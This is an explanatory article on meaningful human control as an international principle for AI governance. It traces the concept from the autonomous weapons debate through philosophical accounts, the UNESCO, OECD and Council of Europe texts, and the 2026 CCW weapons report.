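# Meaningful human control as an international principle for governing AI

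## What meaningful human control means and how it became a proposal for all AI

Meaningful human control means that people understand an automated system well enough, can intervene in time to affect what it does, and can answer for the result. British campaigners introduced the phrase in 2013 in a debate about weapons that choose their own targets. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have since applied it to cars, surgical robots, hiring software and medical advice, and some researchers now want every country to adopt it as a principle in its rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Few people in these debates defend machines that nobody controls. The disagreement is about how much control is enough, what it should cover, and who should have it.

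### From weapons to technology in general

The argument began with *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on legal limits to harm from weapons. A defence minister had told Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But Ministry of Defence officials had written in 2011 that it would be "only a small technical step" to let a drone fire based on its own sensor data, without human approval, and that this could be entirely legal. Article 36 answered that a promise of "human control" alone rules nothing out, because a person always sets some parameters of a mission before a weapon is launched.

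The group proposed three requirements in place of the promise. First, the operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system has selected a given object, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. These requirements apply to each individual attack. Control is no longer meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings, however carefully someone launched it. The group wanted states to write the requirement into a treaty.

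Weapons that fire automatically, such as anti-missile guns on ships, already existed in 2013. Their defenders argue that this automatic firing is lawful because the operator knows how the sensors work and controls where and for how long they run. Article 36 did not reject that defence, but complained that British doctrine contained no guidance on how narrow the limits had to be. So even in the founding text, part of the control consists of limits that a person sets beforehand. Later writers have taken this idea much further.

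Governments in the UN weapons talks quickly adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) gives some reasons. Unlike a ban, it left room for some autonomous functions. People without technical training could understand it, and diplomats could use it to avoid the old dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins. But this looseness also made the phrase ambiguous. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in 2014, noted that people were repeating the phrase without the words "over individual attacks". It could then mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over attacks. These are not equivalent, since a ministry may be able to recall and reprogram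 a weapon even though no officer has judged a particular strike.

Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing for diplomats at those talks, tried to supply the missing content. Its two premises are that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not substantively in control. Before turning to weapons, the paper sets out what strengthens human control over any technology. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, how the technology works and the context of use. A person must act while that information is still fresh, and someone must be able to intervene in time. Identifiable people must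 face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

They concede that "timely" intervention may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that it may come from another system or process instead of a person. This matters for fast software, where much of the human contribution then has to happen earlier. They therefore spread control over three layers: design and training before a conflict, command decisions during it, and accountability afterwards. They do not let the early layers replace the middle one. A general's strategic order is no substitute for judgement at the level of the attack, and a weapon may not pass from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. They treat the word "meaningful" as a marker for work still to do, and they consider where the line falls to be a political choice.

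### Why a person in the loop is not enough

Much of the policy debate uses simpler terms. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until that person approves the action, *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in, and *out of the loop* if nobody approves or watches individual actions. These terms describe a person's position, but not what the person knows or whether he or she could do anything useful.

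*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues that a supervisor's presence does not guarantee effective supervision when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that operators tend to have incomplete information and little time, and that they lean towards accepting whatever the machine proposes. Psychologists call this habit automation bias when people accept a machine's output even though other evidence shows that it is wrong.

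Abbink and colleagues point out that legal control has two uses. It gives someone a duty to prevent harm, and it identifies who must answer for harm that happens anyway. If lawmakers declare a person "in control" merely to have somebody to blame, they punish someone who could not have done otherwise. Abbink and colleagues also warn against overrating human control. Self-driving cars do not get drunk, and in some settings a machine that works more independently will be safer. A good account of control therefore has to explain both why a person with a button to press may still lack control and how people might keep control of a machine they no longer operate directly.

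### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their account of such control on an older debate about free will. Philosophers have long asked how anyone can be responsible for an action that genes, upbringing and brain chemistry helped to cause. Some answer that responsibility requires a special human power to escape causes. On that view, handing a decision to a machine might end responsibility immediately. Compatibilists answer that a person can be responsible for an action with such causes, provided that they have rational control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not try to settle the debate, but they borrow from compatibilism because it leaves open the possibility that people stay responsible for what they do through machines.

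The theory they adapt comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who in 1998 described guidance control, which has two conditions. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that a strong enough reason against the action would have changed what the agent did. A shopper who would put down a coat on learning that it was stolen meets this condition, but a sleepwalker does not. Second, the process must be the agent's own, meaning that the agent understands it and accepts it as his or hers.

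When a person acts through a machine, the process includes the machine, and the two parts become two conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Under the *tracing* condition, any outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. Both conditions are necessary, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not claim that together they are sufficient.

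A system can respond to reasons, or track them, without thinking about ethics. It tracks a reason if its behaviour varies with that reason and not with irrelevant things. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. Tracking departs from ordinary engineering, where control means causal power over the machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a more abstract coordination between what the system does and what its controllers intend.

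### Two banks

This is quite different from the idea of a person in the loop. Suppose, for example, that two banks use machine-learning models to decide on small personal loans.

The first bank bought its model from a vendor, who trained it on old repayment records. A clerk sees each applicant's name, a score and a recommendation, which she can veto. She has several hundred files to clear in a day and gets no explanation of the scores. Suppose everyone agrees that income and existing debt should count and that the applicant's neighbourhood should not. If the model has learned to use neighbourhood as a stand-in for risk, two people with identical finances and different addresses will get different answers. The system then fails the tracking condition, because its decisions depend on something that should not count. The clerk could in theory correct this with her veto, but she cannot see the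 pattern in any single file, so the decisions go out as the model made them.

Tracing also fails, because nobody both understands the system and recognizes that they are answerable for it. The clerk does not know how the model works. The vendor's engineers know the mathematics but regard lending as the bank's responsibility, and the manager who signed the contract assumes that the clerk catches mistakes. When a rejected applicant complains, the clerk is blamed because her name is on the file, even though she never controlled the decision.

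At the second bank, nobody approves or watches individual loans. Before the launch, a credit officer and the developers wrote down which factors the model may use, then changed one factor at a time in trial applications to see whether the decision changed when it should and only then. The model handles only loans below a fixed sum, for applicants who resemble those in the trials. The ordinary lending desk handles the rest. The bank logs every decision. The officer studies the refusals each week, knows the model's typical errors, can suspend it the same day, and has accepted responsibility for its results. This bank may well meet both conditions without a live operator.

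The "may" reflects several difficulties. A weekly review is soon enough for a loan, which the bank can reconsider, but too late for a missile. The conditions also leave open whose reasons the system should track. Shareholders and applicants want different things from a lender, and choosing between them means choosing the norms and values the system should follow. The interview study *Many roads lead to Rome* makes the same point about software that advises physicians. The second bank would also fail the original test from the weapons debate, because no person takes a positive action in each case. Specialists in that debate disagree about what control requires, and their disagreement carries over to a principle for all AI. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report one scholar's view that careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures preserves control, and the opposing view that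 a person must decide on every attack shortly before it happens.

### From philosophy to design

Engineers cannot design for "the relevant moral reasons" without knowing whose reasons are relevant and when. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore propose four properties that a team can work on while designing and running a system. They count the people as part of the system, along with the software.

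First, the system should have an explicit domain of morally loaded situations within which it ought to operate. The idea comes from automated driving, where manufacturers specify the roads and conditions their system can handle and leave the rest to the driver. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to the technical ones. A hammer, for example, can injure someone, but that is not its proper use. For a lender, this might mean refusing to let a loan model screen job applicants even if it predicts their reliability well. Second, the people and the AI need appropriate and compatible representations of what they are dealing with. If the model's "risk" is a missed payment within a year and the officer takes it to mean lasting hardship, she will misread every score. Third, a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, which the clerk's did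 not. Fourth, explicit links should connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The second bank's logs and its named officer are one way to provide these links.

Thirteen researchers developed these properties through structured brainstorming and illustrated them with two imagined cases, automated cars and AI-based hiring. The properties are sensible, but the researchers do not show that systems with all four cause less harm or lead to fewer disputes about blame.

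By then the term had long been used outside the weapons debate. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes its use in many other contexts, always to specify the kind of control that avoids a responsibility gap, a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, finds that interpretations are diverging and offers a general framework that he considers applicable to any technology. He reviews its application in defence, driving and healthcare. In robotic surgery, one of his healthcare examples, the surgeon usually still directs the instruments by hand, so it is hardly a test of control over autonomous machines. Whether the framework's concepts also fit many legal systems and political cultures is a separate question. Much of the theory comes from Delft University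 of Technology in the Netherlands, where Santoni de Sio, van den Hoven, Calvert and all thirteen designers of the four properties were based when they wrote.

### Liu and Xu's proposal for a global principle

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a book chapter from December 2025, explicitly extends meaningful human control from a design idea to a worldwide principle for governing AI. Liu and Xu work at two Chinese universities, one in a school of foreign languages and the other as a psychologist. Their definition requires that people understand how the system reaches decisions, that they can intervene effectively when it strays or creates large risks, and that responsibility for the outcome can be traced to human beings. They adopt tracking and tracing as the practical framework, and concede that control is necessary but not sufficient, since a controllable system may still serve harmful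 aims.

Their first demand is that developers treat controllability as a precondition and build the means of control into the core architecture from the start, not in a later patch. During training, developers would set the conditions that call for human intervention, such as a confidence score below some threshold, and they would keep certain parameters adjustable after release. How much control people keep depends on the stakes. Routine tasks such as data entry may run on their own, medium-risk tasks need supervision, and in high-risk tasks the AI only supports a human decision. Liu and Xu do not apply these levels strictly. One of their main examples of meaningful control is a fleet of driverless taxis whose remote staff help only when a car meets something unusual. That is much closer to the second bank than to a human decision in every case.

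They ask governments to balance innovation against risk, but deny that the two must conflict. They rely on the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who treats automation and human control as separate scales, so that a system can be high on both. They want designers to aim for such systems. They also want the public to help design the mechanisms of control, so that technical elites do not decide on them alone.

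The international part has three components. The first is global core standards with minimum requirements for high-risk systems, including mandatory mechanisms for human intervention and decision logs kept for several years. Countries could add their own rules to suit their culture and level of development. The second is cooperation among regulators, who would share information and enforce the rules jointly. Agreements between states would provide cross-border access to decision data and settle who is liable. The third is technical assistance, training and money for developing countries that lack specialists, infrastructure and regulatory experience. Liu and Xu argue that without this help, only a few states would be able to exercise meaningful control.

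The programme is clear and fairly complete, but the case for its universality is thin. Liu and Xu assert that the international community fundamentally agrees with the goals of meaningful human control and only needs to find the mechanism. Their evidence comes mostly from the weapons debate, and in the same section they report that the term has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. Later they observe that collectivist and individualist societies may rank interests so differently that universal ethical standards are very hard to establish. Their implicit remedy is national supplements, which work only if countries agree on the core and differ only about the additions. That agreement has yet to be shown. For example, two governments may both require a log but disagree about who may read it, especially if a foreign regulator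 is to have access.

Their account of existing law needs correction too. They write that a legal framework for control has emerged globally and that it incorporates meaningful human control, although earlier they call the concept mainly an academic construct. Among their examples is the US Algorithmic Accountability Act, which they present as a law that requires audits for bias and exposes companies to civil liability. It was a bill. The article they cite deals with the 2022 version, and Congress did not pass it. (They are also inconsistent about the history, crediting the concept to the Delft philosophers in their introduction and the term to Article 36 two sections later.)

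The European and Chinese examples are real laws, but they give control to different people. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which puts control with the people who supervise a system. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, in Liu and Xu's reading, oblige providers to check the safety of generated content, which puts control with a company that answers to the state. China's data protection law gives consumers a way to refuse personalised marketing, which puts control with the consumer. Calling all of this meaningful human control assumes the common principle that the examples are supposed to prove.

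### What kind of agreement, and four questions

Proposals for a shared principle often fail to distinguish three kinds of text. Governments use a *principle* to state an aim while leaving the means open, such as keeping banks' lending software under meaningful human control. They use a *binding rule* to require something of a particular party, with a consequence for failing to comply: a bank must be able to suspend its model within a day or pay a fine. Experts use a *technical standard* to specify something that an engineer can build and an inspector can test, such as the data each log entry must contain. Liu and Xu call their global minimum "standards", but states would need a binding rule to make it mandatory and a technical standard to make the logs comparable. Agreement on one kind of text does not guarantee agreement on the others. Governments can endorse a principle because it commits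 them to little, and engineers in rival countries can use the same log format without agreeing on its purpose.

Four questions make it possible to compare what governments and companies have actually adopted.

1. Who must have control? The candidates include the operator on the spot, the organisation that uses the system, its developer, the state, and the people whom its decisions affect.

2. What counts as having it? For some, a person must approve each action. Others accept a power to interrupt, or limits and tests that people set in advance. An answer that mentions only a person's presence would pass the clerk with her veto.

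3. Who checks? A company may certify itself, or a regulator, an outside auditor or a court may examine the evidence. Liu and Xu favour certification before use, with strict tests of whether the system does better than people in similar situations. Such a test measures performance, and a system might pass it while nobody is able to stop it.

4. What follows when control is missing? The consequence may be a ban on use, a fine, liability for damage, a duty to switch the system off, or nothing beyond criticism.

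## International declarations and the Council of Europe treaty

Outside the weapons debate, three international texts come closest to the shared principle that Liu and Xu want. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, revised its AI principles in 2024. That year the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) surveys the international instruments and counts only this treaty as binding. The rest are soft law, which states endorse without being legally bound by it.

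### What the texts require

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) contains the most detailed wording on control. Under its principle of "human oversight and determination", governments should ensure that it is always possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system. People may hand over control in limited contexts because a system works better, but the choice to do so must remain theirs. As a rule, they should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI. A separate passage calls for "final human determination" where a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death.

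The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian research group, summarises the passage on responsibility as a duty to attribute liability to humans, but UNESCO's text also accepts a legal entity such as a company. That makes it easier to satisfy than the tracing condition, which requires a person who understands the system. The first of the two banks described earlier could be liable even though nobody there understood the loan model. The words "as a rule" also allow exceptions. A defibrillator that decides by itself whether to give a shock makes a life-and-death decision, and few people would want it to wait for a doctor's approval. UNESCO offers no test for recognising such exceptions.

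The OECD pays more attention to stopping a system that goes wrong. Its *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* gives the current wording, which says that if systems risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways, mechanisms should ensure, "as appropriate", that they "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". According to a background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 revision was meant to make this possible "by human interaction", but the principle omits those words and does not specify who or what does the overriding, so an automatic cut-off might satisfy it. Another principle of the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names a capacity for human agency and oversight as one example of a safeguard.

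The Council of Europe's treaty, a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the vaguest of the three on human oversight. Article 8 obliges states to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" that suit the context and the risks, but it does not specify that humans must do the overseeing (Council of Europe, 2024). A December 2023 draft still included a paragraph on "human agency and oversight" as one of several options for the preamble, which the final text omits.

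The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) lists forms that oversight can take, including legislation, ethical guidelines, audits, certification, supervisory authorities, technical standards and education programmes. It only encourages states to include human oversight. A government could therefore satisfy Article 8 by ordering audits of the first bank's loan model without giving the clerk any more power.

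Other parts of the treaty provide control after a decision has been made, which helps the rejected applicant more than the clerk. If a system can significantly affect human rights, Article 14 requires that the people concerned get enough information to contest a decision and be able to complain to an authority. The drafters also want decisions to be traceable to specific individuals or entities.

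### What the treaty leaves to each government

Whether an applicant to a private bank would have these rights depends on her government. States must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, states can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. According to the drafters, these measures can be administrative or even voluntary.

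Each state must declare which option it takes, and the declarations listed in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) already differ. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private companies. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures but does not name them. The EU will apply the principles and obligations by implementing its AI Act, which has more precise rules on human oversight.

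The treaty does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although these must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The drafters limit this second exception by keeping ordinary policing within the treaty when national security is not at stake, along with the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

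In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a report for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, Hoxtell (2025) expects the exemptions for national security and most private activity to limit the treaty's effect. "Exemption" is slightly too strong for the private sector, since governments must still address the risks there. But if a voluntary code is enough, a company that ignores it breaks no rule, and its government may still have met its obligation.

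### Who has joined

UNESCO reports that all 193 of its member states adopted the Recommendation. The United States was not a member at the time, having left at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023 but announced in July 2025 that it would leave again, and is due to do so on 31 December 2026. Fewer governments worked on the wording. According to the negotiation record of UNESCO (2021), 48 member states and two observers sent written comments on the draft, although every member could take part in the later meetings.

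The United States, an OECD member, adheres to the organization's AI principles, and so do several non-members such as Brazil. China does not, but it belongs to the G20, which based its own AI recommendation on the OECD text, according to the comparison of international AI documents in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). The same comparison notes that the OECD and UNESCO texts are both addressed to governments and not to companies, although UNESCO offers ethical guidance to everyone involved in AI. A developer can therefore disregard either text without breaching a commitment of its own.

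The treaty has far fewer supporters. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatories, among them the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Ukraine. A signature expresses support, but a signatory must ratify the treaty before its obligations apply in full. Of the 21, only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

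The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. The treaty can take effect only when at least three months have passed after the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified it the day after the October count, it could not have taken effect before February 2027, so it is not in force in December 2026.

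Most countries have not signed the treaty, but for different reasons. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru took part in the negotiations but have not signed. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) found that, as of July 2025, no state from the Global Majority (roughly Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East without their richest states) had signed. Uruguay became the first that September. China and India cannot sign, because until the treaty is in force it is open only to Council of Europe members, the EU and the states that helped to negotiate it. After that, other states can join only by invitation, which requires the consent of every party. The preamble describes a "globally applicable legal framework", but outside Europe, the Council invited only states that shared its values and aims to the negotiations. The treaty therefore cannot show whether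 governments with very different political systems would accept the same binding text. UNESCO's Recommendation is better evidence of agreement across political systems, but it is not binding.

### Summits and the United Nations

Governments have also issued declarations at AI summits. At the first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that listed "appropriate human oversight" among the matters needing attention. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the final statement. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States joined China and dozens of other countries in calling for secure, trustworthy and robust AI,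 but the declaration relied on voluntary initiatives and contained no concrete commitments.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, both limited to civilian uses of AI. A scientific panel of 40 experts assesses the evidence on risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others, starting in Geneva in July 2026. Its topics include human oversight, alongside transparency and accountability, but it cannot require such oversight. Although the Assembly had created both bodies by consensus, the American government said a month later that it rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members.

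These objections are to international authority over AI, not to human oversight, which the American government had endorsed at Bletchley and in the OECD. The open dispute between states is mostly about one of the four questions, that of who checks.

That dispute makes a binding worldwide text unlikely in the near future. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, a commentary on a political science blog, doubts that UN efforts will produce a binding treaty and compares them with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that members of the European Parliament adopted a resolution, by 405 votes to 133, calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The non-proliferation treaty is a more hopeful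 precedent, with nearly universal membership, but it relies on inspectors. Inspectors for AI would need access to companies' and governments' systems, and the United States rejects that kind of international authority.

### Does vague wording help?

The drafters of the Council of Europe treaty deliberately kept its principles vague so that states with different legal traditions could apply them flexibly as the technology changes. A government that would reject a detailed rule can accept a general one, which courts, regulators and later meetings can make more precise. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, called the freedom to adapt measures to national institutions crucial for effective implementation, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention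 on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis from Lund University, Stoyanova writes that the treaty's principles, including oversight, could shape later human rights standards through the courts.

The OECD's record offers some support for this view. A review by the OECD (2024) of how governments had implemented its principles led to the 2024 revision, which made a general text more specific after five years by adding the clause on overriding and decommissioning. The Council of Europe also adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system almost word for word, partly to harmonise the terms that different countries use. Soft law can matter in a lawsuit too. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on eleven voluntary commitments for developers of advanced AI, and companies have been able to report on them publicly since February 2025. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that such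 a report gives a court a record to consult when it considers whether the company took due care.

The three texts are progress in documents, but it is much harder to find a case in which one of them gave somebody control that they did not have before. The treaty allows states to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing law may be enough, and the drafters accept guidance that is not legally binding. The EU, the only party to have ratified the treaty, intends to fulfil its obligations concerning private companies through the AI Act, which it had passed before the treaty opened for signature. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for legal provisions aimed specifically at general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Eight of the jurisdictions it studied had negotiated or signed the treaty, and none of them acquired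 an obligation specific to such models by doing so. This is a narrow test, because the treaty covers AI in general.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, sets out the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's argument that the treaty is "expressive hard law". It has the form of binding law, but for now it works mainly as a signal. Governments that sign gain a reputation for supporting human rights without having to change their laws yet, though they must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. But ratification would set up a conference of the parties, which would interpret the treaty and monitor how states carry it out. The article suggests that governments are cautious partly because of this prospect and partly because parliamentary procedures are slow. If so, some governments prefer the treaty's wording to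 stay vague.

Monitoring could show whether the three texts change anything, but it is weak for all of them. UNESCO helps countries assess how well prepared their laws and institutions are for AI, but this does not check whether people control particular systems. The OECD reviews the implementation, dissemination and continued relevance of its principles, relying partly on governments' own views. Once in force, the treaty would go further by requiring each party to report within two years and to give independent national bodies the powers and resources to oversee compliance. But it provides for no international court or fines. States would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and a party could leave at about three months' notice.

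So far, the record fits the sceptical view better. Vague wording has helped governments agree on definitions and refine their texts, but there is little sign that it has changed who can stop or correct an AI system. The evidence for either view is limited because nobody has systematically measured such changes. The first national reports under the treaty would be a fairer test if they described what supervisors can do as well as which laws exist.

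## Weapons: the autonomous weapons talks and the nuclear pledge

The longest-running attempt to turn human control of AI into international law concerns autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a decision.

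Informal meetings began in 2014. In 2016, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they gave the group three years to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, and left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had just asked for a treaty by 2026. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the parties had settled for the lowest common denominator.

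### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement"

The phrase "meaningful human control" still appears in speeches, but the negotiated texts use other words. To see what each wording would permit, suppose a commander sends an armed drone to spend six hours searching a valley for enemy artillery. The drone compares what its sensors detect with stored profiles, chooses a target and attacks without anyone's approval.

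Article 36, the group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", wanted human control over each individual attack. A single strike soon after launch might meet that requirement if the commander knew the area well. A drone that carries several missiles and moves from one target to the next would not, because nobody assesses the later targets and their surroundings.

In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed eleven guiding principles that do not use the phrase "meaningful human control". Under these principles, people must remain responsible for decisions to use autonomous weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. "Human-machine interaction", which may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that the use is lawful. For a drone that attacks guns in a valley, this interaction includes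 writing the target profiles and choosing the valley. The drone could therefore attack ten guns in a row without another human decision, provided that each attack was lawful.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, revised a draft text as the talks went on. Under the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lawful use requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states "should" ensure through several measures. A person should assess the legal obligations. Those responsible for the weapon should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks so that they can anticipate and control the effects. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and people should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should disable itself. Another measure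 restricts these weapons to "military objects", which, read literally, excludes attacks on people, even enemy soldiers.

Under this draft, the commander could still send the drone, but only within a set area, with a cap on the number of strikes and a way to shut it down. The cap implicitly allows a weapon to make more than one attack by itself, which is a large concession compared with the campaigners' original test.

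"Context-appropriate" lets control vary with the situation. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles on the open sea may need less supervision than a drone over a town. But each army would judge for itself what its situation requires. Delegates were still debating what the phrase means in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the American delegation refused to accept the term "human control" at the March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. She coordinates Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that campaigns for a treaty. Good faith and care describe how a person makes a decision, while control also covers what the person can do afterwards. A commander who honestly and carefully concluded that the valley held only artillery would satisfy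 the American wording even if nobody could call the drone back.

There is a serious legal argument for the American phrase. The law of war judges commanders by what they knew at the time rather than by how the attack turned out, and some delegations object that "human control" does not appear in that law. Pakistan replied that whether the safeguards meet present dangers matters more than whether the words are old. Many delegations rejected the American phrase as too weak, and the group's final report uses a different one.

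### What the September 2026 report dropped

The group adopted its report on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. A week later, delegates from the United States, Brazil and Norway described its central requirement as "control and human judgment", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic and unofficial transcript of a preparatory meeting. In that order, "human" modifies only "judgment", so a government could argue that software may do the controlling as long as a person has exercised judgment at some point. France nevertheless read the report as reaffirming that humans exercise control, and Italy noted that they may do so directly or indirectly. Turkey had already said, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, that these references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant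 direct human control.

The drafters also removed references to several qualities that the weapons should have. The December draft did not mention predictability, traceability or reliability, and participants in a January consultation asked for them, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The chair's draft of 5 June included all three, and they were still in the text on 3 September, when Peru supported them in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Chile was concerned that the draft no longer gave explainability the same status. By the end of the following night, the report mentioned none of the four qualities. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, attributes the weakening of the report to Russia, the United States and others.

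Suppose the commander's drone hits an ambulance. If the drone was predictable, the commander could have foreseen the danger. If it was reliable, such errors are rare. Explainability would let engineers find out why the software mistook the ambulance for a gun, and traceability would let investigators establish who wrote the profile, chose the valley and launched the drone. Without these words, a government can field a drone with an uncertain failure rate, keep poor records and still claim to have followed the report.

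Others could contest that claim. According to the chair, the report still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects, and the law of war prohibits indiscriminate attacks in any case. So the cuts do not legalize anything that was unlawful, but they do remove standards by which an outsider could judge the drone before it hits anything. The loss of traceability matters most for the theory of meaningful human control, because traceability came closest to the theory's tracing condition.

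The December draft also asked for "due regard for ethical considerations", but that reference has since been removed. Some people object to letting a machine choose a human being to kill even when the killing is lawful, and the text no longer addresses their objection.

References to design and development disappeared as well. The chair had earlier deleted a paragraph against making or acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, a deletion Chile and New Zealand regretted. A state could now build and stockpile drones with no means of deactivation and face questions mainly when it used them, although the last draft before adoption still provided for legal reviews. Norway also regretted the absence of a rule requiring a person to authorise material changes to the mission or the targets. Without that rule, a drone that finds no guns might search the next valley or start attacking trucks.

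Human Rights Watch adds that the report covers only international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. The chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", may be slightly wider. On either reading, the report would not cover police use of an autonomous weapon in peacetime.

The definition of these weapons is broader than some states wanted. In den Bosch recorded that it depends on what a system can do, not the purpose it was designed for, so a government cannot exempt a drone by calling it defensive. By implication, though, the definition excludes a weapon that officers send against a particular formation they have identified themselves, while including one that searches for any artillery it can find.

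Even the stronger December draft left each state to review its own weapons, investigate its own incidents and decide what to tell others. It added no consequences for violations beyond those the law already provides, such as war crimes trials.

Norway had warned on 3 September that the compromise was a "razor-thin landing zone" and that further weakening would make it hard to accept. It still accepted the result, as did Austria, which complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Both considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The ICRC agreed, although it regretted the lack of specific guidance for those who develop and use these weapons. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had commended the chair's fuller draft in August.

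### Existing law or a new treaty

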